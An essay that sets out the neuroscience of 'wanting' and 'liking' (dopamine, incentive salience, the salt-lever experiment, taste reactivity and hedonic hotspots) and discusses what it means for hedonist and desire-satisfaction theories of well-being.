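# Wanting, liking and well-being: what the neuroscience of pleasure and desire means for hedonism and desire-satisfaction theories

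## Pleasure, desire and theories of well-being

Well-being, as philosophers use the word, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Hedonists explain it in terms of pleasure, and desire theorists explain it in terms of people getting what they want. Both rely on an everyday understanding of pleasure and desire, and neuroscience has raised some doubts about that understanding since the late 1980s. The brain processes that make a person or an animal pursue a reward are partly separate from those that make the reward pleasant, and in some conditions the pursuit intensifies while the pleasure does not.

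A woman addicted to a drug has injected it for fifteen years. Seeing a syringe, or the street where she used to buy, sets off an urge strong enough to send her across the city for a dose. The drug now gives her little pleasure. When she gets her dose, is she better off for it?

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), the neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that repeated bingeing leaves the dopamine-related brain systems of susceptible drug users over-reactive for years, so that cues for the drug can trigger intense urges even after the enjoyment has declined. This pattern is not typical of everyone with an addiction. *Pleasure and Addiction* (2013) draws on interviews with 69 people dependent on opioids or alcohol. One group named pleasure as their main reason for using, though they also saw that the damage was getting in the way of the pleasant life they wanted.

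Real cases are also hard to judge because a dose costs money, ruins health and holds off withdrawal, and any of these could sway a verdict. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit removed most of these complications with a thought experiment. He imagined injecting someone with an addictive drug that would give them an extremely strong desire for another injection every morning, and then supplying the drug for life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* states that taking the drug brings no pleasure, but going without it brings severe suffering. Parfit thought few people would accept the offer, as Chris Heathwood notes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. Yet anyone who accepted would have a powerful desire satisfied every day.

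### Three claims about pleasure and desire

A theory of well-being is about what is good *for* someone. This differs from what is beautiful or morally admirable. A Vermeer may be serene, for example, but serenity doesn't benefit the painting. What is good for someone also differs from what is merely useful, such as money, which helps people get other things. The theories disagree about which of those other things are good in themselves.

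According to hedonism, only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only displeasure is bad. If a hot bath does someone good, that is because it is pleasant or leads to something else that is. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, measured the value of a pleasure by its duration and intensity. On this view, the woman's dose benefits her very little, apart from any misery it spares her.

Motivational hedonism is the psychological claim that only pleasure and the avoidance of displeasure ultimately move people. Bentham held both this view and hedonism about well-being, writing in 1789 that pain and pleasure "point out what we ought to do" and "determine what we shall do". But the two views are independent, since someone could think that only pleasure is good for people but that people constantly pursue other things and are worse off for it.

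If a soldier chooses a painful death to save her comrades, a motivational hedonist must find a pleasure she was really after, perhaps the joys of an afterlife or half a second of satisfaction at her own heroism. Joseph Butler and David Hume objected in the eighteenth century that people plainly want things other than pleasure, including esteem, knowledge, revenge and the happiness of others. Hedonists usually reply that people want these things only because they expect pleasure from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* grants that a hedonist can tell such a story about any motive, but adds that this is no reason to believe the story.

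Desire-satisfaction theory holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied, with stronger desires counting for more. In the theory's technical sense, a desire is satisfied when the thing desired comes about, whether or not the person ever learns of it. In another of Parfit's examples, you meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, you strongly want the stranger to recover, and you never meet again. The stranger later recovers without your knowing. The simplest version of the theory implies that this recovery makes your life go better. Parfit found that implausible, and many desire theorists restrict the theory to avoid it. Still, a satisfied desire differs from a feeling of satisfaction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) traces some of the appeal of defining pleasure by satisfied desire to a confusion between the two.

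For the woman with the syringe, the simplest desire theory gives a verdict opposite to the hedonist's. She strongly wanted the dose and she got it, so in that respect she is better off, and the fiercer the craving, the greater the benefit. (The theory can still condemn her addiction overall, if it frustrates enough of her other desires.)

According to a third family of theories, objective list theories, some things like friendship or knowledge are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Research on reward is less directly relevant to these theories.

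### Why the theories seem to agree

Hedonism and desire-satisfaction theory usually agree about what is good for a person. If someone wants soup, orders it and enjoys it, both theories imply that the meal was good for them. They differ only over why. Hedonists say it was good because the person enjoyed it, while desire theorists say it was good because the person got what they wanted.

Hedonism and desire-satisfaction theories are hard to tell apart partly because wanting and pleasure usually go together. According to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (2019), a discussion of how well indirect tests of attitude predict what people do, the strength of a thing's attraction should normally be in proportion to the pleasure it gives. Addiction is the most prominent exception. Each theory can also explain the other's best examples. A desire theorist can say that pleasure looks like a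 basic good because nearly everyone wants it, and a hedonist can say that getting what one wants looks like a basic good because it is usually pleasant.

Economics came to depend on this overlap. Heathwood recounts how A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, accepted that welfare consists of states of consciousness but needed something he could measure. He chose money, which he saw could measure those states only indirectly, through what people desire and avoid. This works as long as the strength of a desire is a fair guide to the pleasure it leads to. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated welfare as the satisfaction of preferences.

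Thought experiments describe cases in which a person gets pleasure without getting what they want, or the reverse. Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, would give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life, such as that of writing a great novel, without their knowing that none of it was real. The machine would supply the pleasure but leave the desire to write a novel unsatisfied. Parfit's drug would satisfy a desire without giving any pleasure, and something close to it exists. Besides the drug users, Berridge describes patients with Parkinson's disease whose dopamine-stimulating medication leaves them with compulsions to gamble or shop, apparently with no added pleasure when they do. If wanting and enjoying can separate in actual people, then which of them matters is a practical question as well as a theoretical one.

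### The simple picture of pleasure

Much of this rests on an old idea of pleasure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure calls the simple picture: pleasure is a single feeling, familiar to everyone from experience, which makes an experience good and attractive to the extent that it is present. John Locke held a similar view, taking pleasure and pain to be "simple ideas" that people can learn about only by feeling them. The picture was most influential in the psychology, economics and philosophy of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. It appealed because it used one feeling to explain both why people pursue sweets, company and success and why they have reason to.

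Four separate claims are bundled together here.

- Pleasure is one kind of thing. The enjoyment of a hot bath and the enjoyment of seeing a son grow up have some ingredient in common. Henry Sidgwick, the last of the great Victorian utilitarians, looked for a constant felt quality in his own pleasures and could not find one.
- Pleasure is conscious. Whoever has it feels it. Many scientists now think that pleasure, or at least the core of it, can occur without awareness.
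- Pleasure motivates. People pursue what they find pleasant, and they do so because it is pleasant. Sidgwick objected that excitement adds motivation out of proportion to the pleasure in it.
- Pleasure is good for the person who has it. Most people accept this for innocent pleasures, but Aristotle thought some pleasures disgraceful, and critics of hedonism deny that enjoying another's pain has any value.

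A person can give up one of these claims and keep the rest. For instance, they might decide that there are several kinds of pleasure, all of them conscious, attractive and good.

There is, however, an argument for connecting goodness with motivation. If pleasure is good purely because of how it feels, and has no built-in connection with pursuit, then it looks like a remarkable coincidence that animals seek pleasure and avoid pain instead of doing the opposite. Natural selection can explain why animals that already pursue pleasure came to enjoy nourishing food, but it is less clear how it explains why they pursue pleasure in the first place. Several twentieth-century philosophers, including William Alston, concluded that pleasure must be connected with desire by its nature. Evidence that pleasure and desire have partly separate causes in the brain makes that conclusion harder to hold, at least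 in its strongest form. The puzzle would then remain, but its answer would have to come from biology instead of from a definition.

### "Wanting", "liking" and learning

Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson began dividing reward into three components in the late 1980s and early 1990s. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a paper on the loss of pleasure in mental illness, lists them as wanting, liking and learning. A regular at a café shows all three. The smell of coffee from the doorway catches her attention and draws her in, which is wanting. The first mouthful is pleasant, which is liking. After a few weeks, the sign at the corner makes her expect coffee, which is learning. Learning covers all associations and predictions from past rewards. The balance between the components shifts as she seeks the coffee, drinks it and has had enough.

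The words *wanting* and *liking* can mislead because each can mean two things. Berridge puts them in quotation marks when he means core processes that an experimenter can detect from outside, and omits the marks when he means the conscious states that people ordinarily have in mind.

"Wanting" is incentive salience, a process that depends on the chemical messenger dopamine and makes a reward or its cue attention-grabbing and attractive. It "need not have a conscious goal", according to a passage quoted in *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*. Wanting without quotation marks is ordinary desire, which includes considered wishes, such as the wish to have a tooth seen to, that may exert no pull at all. "Liking" is the core reaction to a reward's pleasantness. Experimenters infer it from behaviour. A newborn given something sweet licks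 its lips and moves its mouth in a relaxed rhythm, while one given something bitter gapes and shakes its head. Liking without quotation marks is enjoyment that the person feels.

Writers put "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks to avoid assuming that these processes come with feelings. They often do, so the marks don't mean that a process is unconscious. Not all authors use the terms in the same way. *Can they Feel?*, on patients who are aware but cannot communicate, uses "wanting" for both conscious desire and unconscious incentive salience.

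Until the late 1980s, Berridge and his colleagues thought "wanting" and "liking" were two aspects of the same process. He reports being surprised and disappointed when interfering with dopamine in rats changed wanting but not liking. Some researchers still doubt how deep the division goes. Edmund Rolls argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) that a single specification of a goal explains both why an animal works for a reward and the emotion it feels on receiving it. This is economical, because the same genes serve both functions. It would also explain why pursuit and enjoyment usually match, but it is less of an objection to the idea that they can later separate, because a drug or disease can still change one effect of a common cause without changing the other.

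The convention also exposes an ambiguity in the case of the woman with the syringe. She "wants" the drug intensely, but she may not want it, since on reflection she may wish she could stop. A desire theorist has to decide which of these states counts toward her well-being. Heathwood suggests counting only desires for what a person finds truly appealing, and setting aside a mere disposition to go and get something.

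### From a brain finding to a claim about value

Experiments on reward can show directly that two processes have different causes, that one can change while the other stays the same, or that a reaction occurs in people who report no feeling. These results bear on the first three claims of the simple picture. They also bear on motivational hedonism, because it is a claim about how minds work.

Drawing conclusions about well-being from these findings takes two further steps. The first goes from "liking", the measured reaction, to liking, the conscious feeling. Much of the evidence comes from invasive experiments on rodents, and a rat's facial expression is evidence of what a person would feel only if the expression and the feeling share a mechanism. That assumption is empirical, so more research can support or undermine it. The second step goes from liking, or from desire, to what is good for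 someone, and more data of the same kind will not help to justify it.

Research has found that in some people the urge for a drug has grown while the pleasure has faded. Whether the drug still benefits them depends on what is good for a person. If only pleasure is good for them, the drug now does them little good, but if satisfying any strong desire is good for them, each dose does them a lot of good. Philosophers often reason in the other direction. They judge that the dose plainly does not benefit the user and conclude that the simplest desire theory is false. The research shows that the case is realistic, but the claim that the dose does not benefit the user is a judgement about value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being holds that every theory of well-being rests on reflective judgement of this sort, including those that use empirical evidence.

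Older arguments for hedonism have the same gap. One is that only pleasure ultimately moves people, and only what ultimately moves people is good, so only pleasure is good. Even if psychologists proved the first premise, the second would still need a defence. A related argument starts from the felt quality of pleasure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hedonism points out, "quality" can mean either character or value, and showing that pleasure has a distinctive character does not show that it has value.

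The neuroscience still matters to hedonists. They hold that one thing, pleasure, is good, so if the word covers two or more states that can vary independently, they have to say which they mean. "Liking" is the obvious candidate, and people might be better off without "wanting". But the word "pleasure" has always suggested something good, and to that extent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure observes, deciding which state to call pleasure is partly a question about value.

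## "Wanting": dopamine and the pull of rewards

Many people think of dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical. The idea grew out of experiments with electrodes. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in Montreal, reported that rats would press a lever hundreds of times an hour if each press sent a brief current into certain places deep in the brain. The rats got no other reward, and Olds soon wrote of "pleasure centers".

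In New Orleans, the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave some of his patients similar electrodes and a button to work them. One young man, whom Heath called B-19 and was trying to turn from homosexual to heterosexual, pressed the button more than a thousand times in a single session and protested when the staff took it away. Another patient said the current made him feel that he was building up to an orgasm, and that he kept pressing frantically because he never got there, so B-19's pressing may not have been a sign of bliss either.

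The number of presses shows how strongly a person is driven to press again, which may not match how much they enjoy it. People check their phones many times a day, and few would say they do it out of delight. Berridge and Robinson (1998) similarly point out in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* that the usual animal tests measure how much an animal chooses, eats or works for something, and that researchers then infer enjoyment by assuming that animals want things exactly as much as they like them.

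One electrode experiment casts doubt on that assumption. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the lateral hypothalamus in rats. Current there makes rats eat avidly, and they will also work to receive it. The stimulation did not increase the licking movements that sweet tastes evoke. If anything, it increased the gapes and headshakes that go with disgust. The rats seem to have eaten more despite the taste.

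Researchers linked dopamine to reward because rewarding electrical stimulation of the brain activates dopamine neurons, and because animals on dopamine-blocking drugs stop working for food and other rewards. Around 1980 the neuroscientist Roy Wise proposed that dopamine synapses turn sensations into what "we experience as pleasure, euphoria or 'yumminess'". On this view, an animal on a blocker loses interest because nothing is enjoyable any more. Wise later withdrew the claim, but by then it had spread widely.

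### Taking dopamine away

If dopamine makes food pleasant, a rat without dopamine should not enjoy sugar. Berridge and Robinson tested this by injecting 28 rats with a toxin that kills dopamine neurons. They injected it where the fibres leading to the striatum, a large structure deep in the forebrain, run close together. Ten control rats received the same fluid without the toxin. Most of the rats given the toxin stopped eating and would have starved, so the experimenters fed them through a tube. The results come from the twelve that were still refusing all food 17 days after surgery.

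Since these rats no longer pursued food, the experimenters ran sugar water or bitter quinine straight into their mouths and filmed the reactions. The rats still reacted normally to sweetness, licking at sugar as often as the controls did and more at a strong solution than at a weak one. They also gaped at quinine.

A small remnant of dopamine might be enough for pleasure, so it matters how much the rats had lost. Summaries often give a figure of 98 to 99 percent, which is true of only some of the rats. Eight of the twelve had lost about 99 percent in the upper striatum and 85 percent in the nucleus accumbens, a lower part of the striatum that is central to reward. Three had lost 99 percent in both. Finding no difference in a group of three is weak evidence that none exists. The results from the group of eight are more persuasive. The pleasure theory predicts that losing dopamine would reduce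 licking reactions to sugar, but these rats averaged 5.9 reactions, compared with 3.3 for the controls.

The poisoned rats' reactions to taste were more than brainstem reflexes. Rats still lick at sugar after a surgeon disconnects the forebrain from the brainstem, so Berridge and Robinson tested whether the poisoned rats were licking only by reflex, while the rest of the brain no longer registered anything good. Three times, they gave eight of the rats a new sweet drink and then made them ill with lithium chloride. The rats came to gape at the drink, just as the controls did, and that kind of learning requires the forebrain. Diazepam, a sedative that makes food more palatable to normal rats, also increased the poisoned rats' licking.

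Studies of drugs that block dopamine receptors conflicted at first. One laboratory found that the blocker pimozide reduced rats' licking at sugar, as the pleasure theory predicts, whereas Berridge's group had found no such effect with a different blocker. The two groups then re-examined the question together and found that the rats' reactions were normal in the first minute. Licking at sugar faded over the following minutes, but so did gaping at quinine, which should have continued if the rats had lost only their pleasure. The researchers concluded that the drug was gradually making it harder for the rats to move.

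In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Terry Robinson and Berridge (2024) cite several studies in which suppressing dopamine reduced how much people wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they liked them. They also cite taste tests in which patients with Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine neurons, gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they had become apathetic about these and other rewards. The disease usually spares more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens than in the parts of the striatum that control movement, so it is a milder test than the rats' lesions. But the patients' ratings are direct evidence of felt pleasure, unlike rats' facial expressions.

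### Adding dopamine

Raising dopamine should then increase pursuit and leave enjoyment unchanged. Peciña and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, studied mice with a mutation that left them with a tenth of the normal amount of dopamine transporter, the protein that clears dopamine from the gaps between neurons. These mice had 70 percent more dopamine in those gaps than ordinary mice, and they ate and drank more. When they had to run down an alley for a sweet reward, they set off sooner, paused less often and needed fewer trials to learn the task. But they did not lick more than ordinary mice when they tasted sugar.

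These mice had lived with extra dopamine since before birth, and their brains may have adapted to it. Amphetamine, which releases dopamine within minutes, avoids that problem. In 2000 Cindy Wyvell and Berridge trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and separately taught them that a light meant free sugar. They then injected amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens and occasionally switched on the light, with no sugar available. The drug increased the burst of pressing that the light triggered. At the same doses, it did not increase licking when the rats tasted sugar.

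Researchers disagree about whether dopamine makes rewards more attractive. *Putting desire on a budget*, a paper on dopamine and energy use, describes experiments by John Salamone and colleagues in which changing dopamine affected how hard rats would work for the better of two foods, but not which one they preferred when both were free. The paper presents this as evidence against the idea that dopamine adds to the appeal of preferred foods.

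An effect on effort would explain the behavior of the mice in the alley quite well. It is a less convincing explanation of why the rats ignored food right in front of them, although even chewing might be too much work for a rat with almost no dopamine. Which view is right matters little to hedonists, because on both views dopamine changes pursuit but not enjoyment. It matters more to desire theorists, since being willing to work for something may not amount to desiring it.

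### The salt experiment

All these findings fit a simple view of how cues come to attract an animal. The animal has enjoyed sugar in the past, the cue brings back the sugar's learned value, and dopamine makes the cue more or less attractive. An experiment on salt suggests that this view is incomplete.

Animals are often drawn to a cue that signals a reward. Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food, but he kept them in harnesses. According to the 2026 review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, some of them might have walked up to the bell if they had been free to. Rats will approach a metal lever that signals sugar, then sniff and nibble it, even though nibbling gets them nothing.

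Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained twelve rats with three such levers. (Terry Robinson, who developed the theory with Berridge, is a different person.) One lever slid out of the wall with its own sound, and a pump then squirted salt water into the rat's mouth through a fixed tube. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and the rats gaped when they tasted it. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats did not have to press anything. After at least 50 pairings, they nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

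One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the signals of a severe salt shortage. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been in this state. The next day the levers came out again with the pumps switched off.

The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it within seconds and grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the lever that signalled nothing. None of them had tasted salt since the injections, and every earlier taste had been disgusting. The experimenters did not turn the pump back on until later that day, and the rats then licked at the salt water as they would at something sweet. Five days after the test, when the rats' sodium was back to normal, the lever had lost much of its attraction,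 although they had not tasted the strong solution again in the meantime.

These rats cannot have been pursuing a pleasure they remembered, because salt this strong had never given them any. A motivational hedonist could reply that the rats anticipated a pleasure they had never had. The experiment does not rule this out, because more than four-fifths of the rats also licked as if tasting something pleasant when the lever was out and no salt had come, so the cue was apparently "liked" as well as "wanted". The experiment therefore separates "wanting" from learned value but not from "liking".

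Earlier experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine seem to point the other way. Rats that had learned to perform an action for salt did not work harder for it when they first ran short of salt. They had to taste it in that state first. Mike Robinson and Berridge suggest that a distinctive cue makes the difference. A lever that has always come with salt can itself become attractive, whereas a rat that must judge whether an action is worthwhile relies on how the outcome tasted before. If they are right, a rat can be drawn to a cue while still expecting the reward to be bad.

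### A formula for "wanting"

The idea that need and cue combine immediately is older than the salt experiment. Berridge traces it to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that hunger makes a food cue more attractive, much as it makes food taste better. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) puts the idea into mathematical form.

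Let *r* be the value that an animal has learned to attach to a reward, positive if the reward was pleasant and negative if it was nasty. Let κ (kappa) stand for the animal's present bodily state compared with its state during learning. κ is 1 if nothing has changed, more than 1 if the need has grown, and between 0 and 1 if the need has shrunk. The pull of a cue is then

pull = *f*(*r*, κ) + γ × (learned value of whatever comes next)

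where γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. When κ is 1, the pull is simply the learned value. There is a separate κ for each appetite, which is why a shortage of salt made the salt lever attractive and did nothing for the sugar lever.

The obvious choice for *f* is multiplication, κ × *r*. If a rat's hunger doubles κ, a food cue attracts it twice as strongly. Drugs fit this version too, since amphetamine magnifies the pull of a cue that was already attractive. Salt does not. Take a learned value of −1.3, which Zhang and colleagues use in their simulations, and let the need for salt grow:

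| κ | Multiplying: κ × *r* | Adding: *r* + log κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
| 5 | −6.5 | +0.3 |

A negative number multiplied by a positive one stays negative, so under the multiplying version the salt lever should have become more repulsive as the rats' need grew. Adding the natural logarithm of κ raises the value instead. With these numbers, the value rises above zero once κ exceeds about 3.7, and the rat begins to approach the lever.

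Letting κ itself turn negative could also give a positive result, but it would reverse the order of a set of rewards, whereas addition preserves it. Suppose a rat dislikes three salt solutions, the strongest most of all. Multiplying each value by −1 would make the strongest solution the rat's favourite and the mildest its least favourite. Zhang and colleagues think this unrealistic, because the least bad of several bad options usually remains the best when they all improve.

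Still, it is a little unsatisfying to multiply in some cases and add in others, depending on which gives the right answer. Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, argue that multiplication is enough if salt water has more than one value for the rat. It supplies salt, which is good, but it could also push the salt in the blood too high, which is bad. Each effect has its own need factor.

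In Smith and Read's example, a strong salt solution scores 1 as a supply of salt and −1 as a danger. The supply score is multiplied by the rat's need for salt, and the danger score is always multiplied by 2. When the need is 1, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, and the rat avoids the solution. When the need is 3, the total is 3 − 2 = +1, and the rat approaches it. A moderate solution scores only 0.5 as a supply but carries no danger, so at a need of 3 it totals 1.5 and is still the better option. The strong solution becomes the better option once the need passes 4. Smith and Read accept this but say that a living animal's need probably never gets that high.

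So addition is necessary only if the cue has a single value. Either way, a change in the body can make a repulsive cue attractive before the animal has any new experience of the reward.

### Dopamine as a learning signal

Many neuroscientists think dopamine's main function is to drive learning. On this account, dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. If a drop of juice has a reward value of 1, an unexpected drop gives an error of 1, a fully expected drop gives an error of 0, and a fully expected drop that never arrives gives an error of −1. The animal adjusts its expectation after each error and stops learning when the errors reach 0.

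The evidence comes mainly from recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues. At first the neurons fired when juice arrived. Once a light had reliably preceded the juice, they fired at the light and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to appear, they fired less at the moment it was due. This counts against the theory that dopamine is pleasure, since a monkey presumably still enjoys a drink it expected.

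Deciding between prediction error and incentive salience is harder, because a cue that predicts a reward usually also attracts. In 2003 Samuel McClure, Nathaniel Daw and Read Montague proposed that the two are the same, since a cue's attraction is its learned value, which prediction errors have built up. The salt experiment counts against this because the rats received no salt between the last disgusting squirt and their first eager approach, so they had no pleasant surprise from which to learn a better value.

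Zhang and colleagues describe another attempt to separate wanting from prediction. Rats learned that two cues always came in succession before sugar. The earlier cue provided all the new information, since everything after it was predictable, but the rats approached most eagerly during the later one, just before the sugar. Amphetamine selectively strengthened the response to the later cue among neurons in the ventral pallidum, which relays reward signals. If the drug amplified predictions, it should have strengthened mostly the response to the earlier cue. However, the recordings come from neurons downstream of dopamine, so they show how dopamine affects other cells, not what dopamine neurons themselves signal.

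Some learning about rewards can also take place without dopamine. *Dopamine in the Brain*, a review of dopamine's role in addiction, describes mice genetically engineered so that they could not make dopamine. Given caffeine to get them moving, the mice explored a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. On a later day, after their dopamine was restored with levodopa, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, they showed that they had learned where the food was. They needed dopamine to go after the food but not to learn its location.

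There is still good evidence that dopamine plays a part in learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to switch on rats' dopamine neurons just as an expected reward arrived, which created an artificial surprise. The rats then learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored.

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues raised another challenge to the prediction-error account. They argued that dopamine release in mice fits a different kind of learning, in which the animal looks back from a reward to find its likely cause. When they gave mice sugar at random times, the dopamine response grew with experience, although the sugar remained just as hard to predict. Lechen Qian and colleagues replied in 2025 with an experiment in which extra rewards weakened the dopamine response to a cue if they came unannounced, but not if they had their own cue. A prediction-error model that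 included the waiting time between trials could explain this result, but Jeong's model could not.

Others have tried to build bodily need into the learning account. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a 2019 study in rats, found that the taste of salt normally pushed dopamine neurons below their resting activity. In salt-depleted rats, the same taste set off peaks larger than those the researchers had seen with sugar. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models such responses by adding to an ordinary learning model a term for how far the body is from its proper balance. These results concern salt that the animal is tasting, and a learning theory has more difficulty explaining the lever that attracted rats before they had tasted anything. But a signal can both teach and attract, and it doesn't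 have to be pleasure to do either.

### Pleasure in music

Music is more of a problem for the separation of wanting from liking. In 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues had 27 volunteers listen to music once each after taking levodopa, risperidone (which blocks dopamine receptors) and a placebo. Levodopa increased both the pleasure they reported and the amount of their own money they would spend on songs, and risperidone reduced both. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder*, a 2022 review, takes the result to show that dopamine helps cause musical pleasure.

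Brain imaging also links dopamine to musical pleasure. According to *Biological principles for music and mental health* (2023), dopamine activity in the nucleus accumbens surges when music gives people chills, and the region responds more strongly to music that a listener likes more. Imaging alone could not show that dopamine causes the pleasure, because it might merely accompany it. When Ferreri's experiment changed dopamine, the reported pleasure changed with it, an effect that the taste studies did not find.

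There are a few ways to reconcile the two. Risperidone also blocks serotonin receptors and can make people drowsy, so the fall in pleasure may not be due to dopamine alone, though this would not explain the rise with levodopa. Dopamine might also act indirectly, through the brain's own opioids. *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans*, a 2026 imaging study, cites recent evidence that opioid receptors play a prominent part in the response to pleasurable music.

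The explanation that best fits incentive salience theory is that much of the enjoyment of music lies in anticipating what comes next. A sip of milkshake is pleasant at once, but a song takes minutes to build up to its chorus. If dopamine makes listeners more eager for the chorus, their ratings of "pleasure" could rise even if the chorus itself is no more pleasant. A single rating at the end of a song cannot separate anticipation from enjoyment, but asking for separate ratings as the song plays might help, if listeners can tell the two apart.

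Alternatively, dopamine may add to some felt pleasures, and wanting and liking may separate cleanly for simple tastes but not for everything people enjoy. It matters to hedonists which explanation is right. If eagerness for the chorus is part of what it feels like to enjoy a song, they will have to say whether that eagerness is itself a pleasure or only a desire for one.

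## "Liking": how the brain produces pleasure reactions

Much of the evidence that dopamine does not produce pleasure comes from counting how often rats lick at sugar. If licking is a poor guide to pleasure, that evidence is weak. Researchers have also used licking to look for places in the brain where a drug makes sugar more pleasant, and places where damage makes it less pleasant.

### The taste reactivity test

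In the early 1970s, Jacob Steiner studied the faces newborn babies make at different tastes, and Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren adapted the method for rats in 1978. A pump pushes a drink into the rat's mouth through a fixed tube for about a minute while a camera films its face from below. The rat does not have to approach, choose or work for the drink, so a change in how much it wants the drink should not affect its facial reactions.

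Observers then watch the film in slow motion and count two groups of movements. The positive group consists of small rhythmic tongue protrusions, larger sideways protrusions, and licking of the forepaws. The negative group includes gapes, headshakes, face washing, chin rubbing and flailing of the forelimbs. Long, repetitive movements would outweigh rarer ones if observers counted every repetition, so five seconds of paw licking typically counts the same as one sideways protrusion.

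*Pleasures of the brain* (Berridge, 2003) describes similar reactions in other species. Chimpanzees and orangutans occasionally raise the corners of their mouths at a sweet taste. Monkeys have different facial muscles and make fewer expressions with the middle of the face, but they stick out their tongues rhythmically at sweet things and gape at bitter ones. The timing of these movements scales with body size in the same way across species, which suggests that the movements share a common evolutionary origin.

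### Do the movements indicate pleasure?

A rat's licking seems to reflect liking, not just the detection of something sweet. Rats also lick at fats and mild salt, and an observer watching a baby can tell whether the baby seems to like a taste, but not whether it is weak salt or weak sugar. Reactions to the same taste can also change or even reverse. Hungry rats lick more at sugar than full ones do. The salt-starved rats in the lever experiment licked at brine that had made them gape before, and rats gape at a sweet drink after it has been followed by illness. Morales (2024), in *Dissociable Mesocorticolimbic Contributions to Pleasure and Motivation*, points out that hunger shifts people's ratings of how pleasant food tastes in much the same way.

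A more serious objection is that the movements do not require the forebrain. Rats with a disconnected forebrain still make them, and babies born without a working forebrain react in similar ways. Few people would say that the brainstem alone can enjoy sugar, so the movements may not be evidence of enjoyment.

However, these simpler reactions are less flexible. In rats without a connected forebrain, hunger does not increase licking at sugar, and a shortage of salt does not make brine acceptable. These rats also cannot learn to gape at a drink that made them ill. In an intact rat, the forebrain adjusts the brainstem's reactions to what the animal needs and what has happened to it. Smiling also depends on nerve cells in the brainstem, and nobody concludes from this that smiles reveal nothing about pleasure. Still, this argument shows only that licking follows how good the taste is for the rat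 at that moment, not whether the rat feels anything.

Another difficulty is that the way rats lick when drinking from a spout could suggest that dopamine contributes to enjoyment. Dopamine-blocking drugs change the pattern of these licks much as watering down the sugar would. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, attribute the change to motivation, which affects voluntary drinking but should not affect reactions to a drink delivered by a pump. This explanation is plausible, but the case for separating "wanting" from "liking" then depends partly on which of these two measures of enjoyment one trusts.

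Some researchers define positive emotion differently. Rolls identifies it with the states that rewards produce, where a reward is anything an animal will work for. This definition is easy to test, but Berridge objects that an animal may work for something only because it ends an unpleasant state. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held that positive emotion is always a conscious feeling, and proposed that the high-pitched calls rats make when people tickle them are a kind of laughter. Rats also make these calls when they invade another rat's territory, so the calls may not always express joy.

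### Hedonic hotspots

If licking tracks pleasantness, researchers can use it to find out where in the brain a change makes sugar more pleasant. They inject a drug, typically a fifth of a microlitre, and then run the taste test. To see how far the drug acted, they look for Fos, a protein that many neurons produce when they become active. In most of these experiments, the affected area extends only a few tenths of a millimetre from the injection.

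A drug that activates mu-opioid receptors, on which morphine mainly acts, has different effects depending on where it is injected in a rat's nucleus accumbens, which has a volume of nearly 10 cubic millimetres. In one cubic millimetre in the upper front part of the medial shell, a region of the nucleus accumbens, the drug at least doubles licking in response to sugar. Toward the back of the shell, it cuts this licking by about half. The rats eat more after either injection, so an injection at the back makes them eat more of a food that they seem to enjoy less.

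The cubic millimetre at the front is a hedonic hotspot, and the area at the back is what Berridge and his colleagues call a coldspot. They have found similar pairs in several other structures:

| Structure | Where "liking" increases | What increases it there | What happens nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens | Upper front of the medial shell | Opioids, orexin, endocannabinoids, muscimol | Opioids reduce it toward the back |
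| Ventral pallidum | Back half | Opioids, orexin, light | Opioids reduce it toward the front |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Front, near the midline | Opioids, orexin, light | All three reduce it further back and to the side |
| Insula | Far back | Opioids, orexin, light | All three reduce it further forward |

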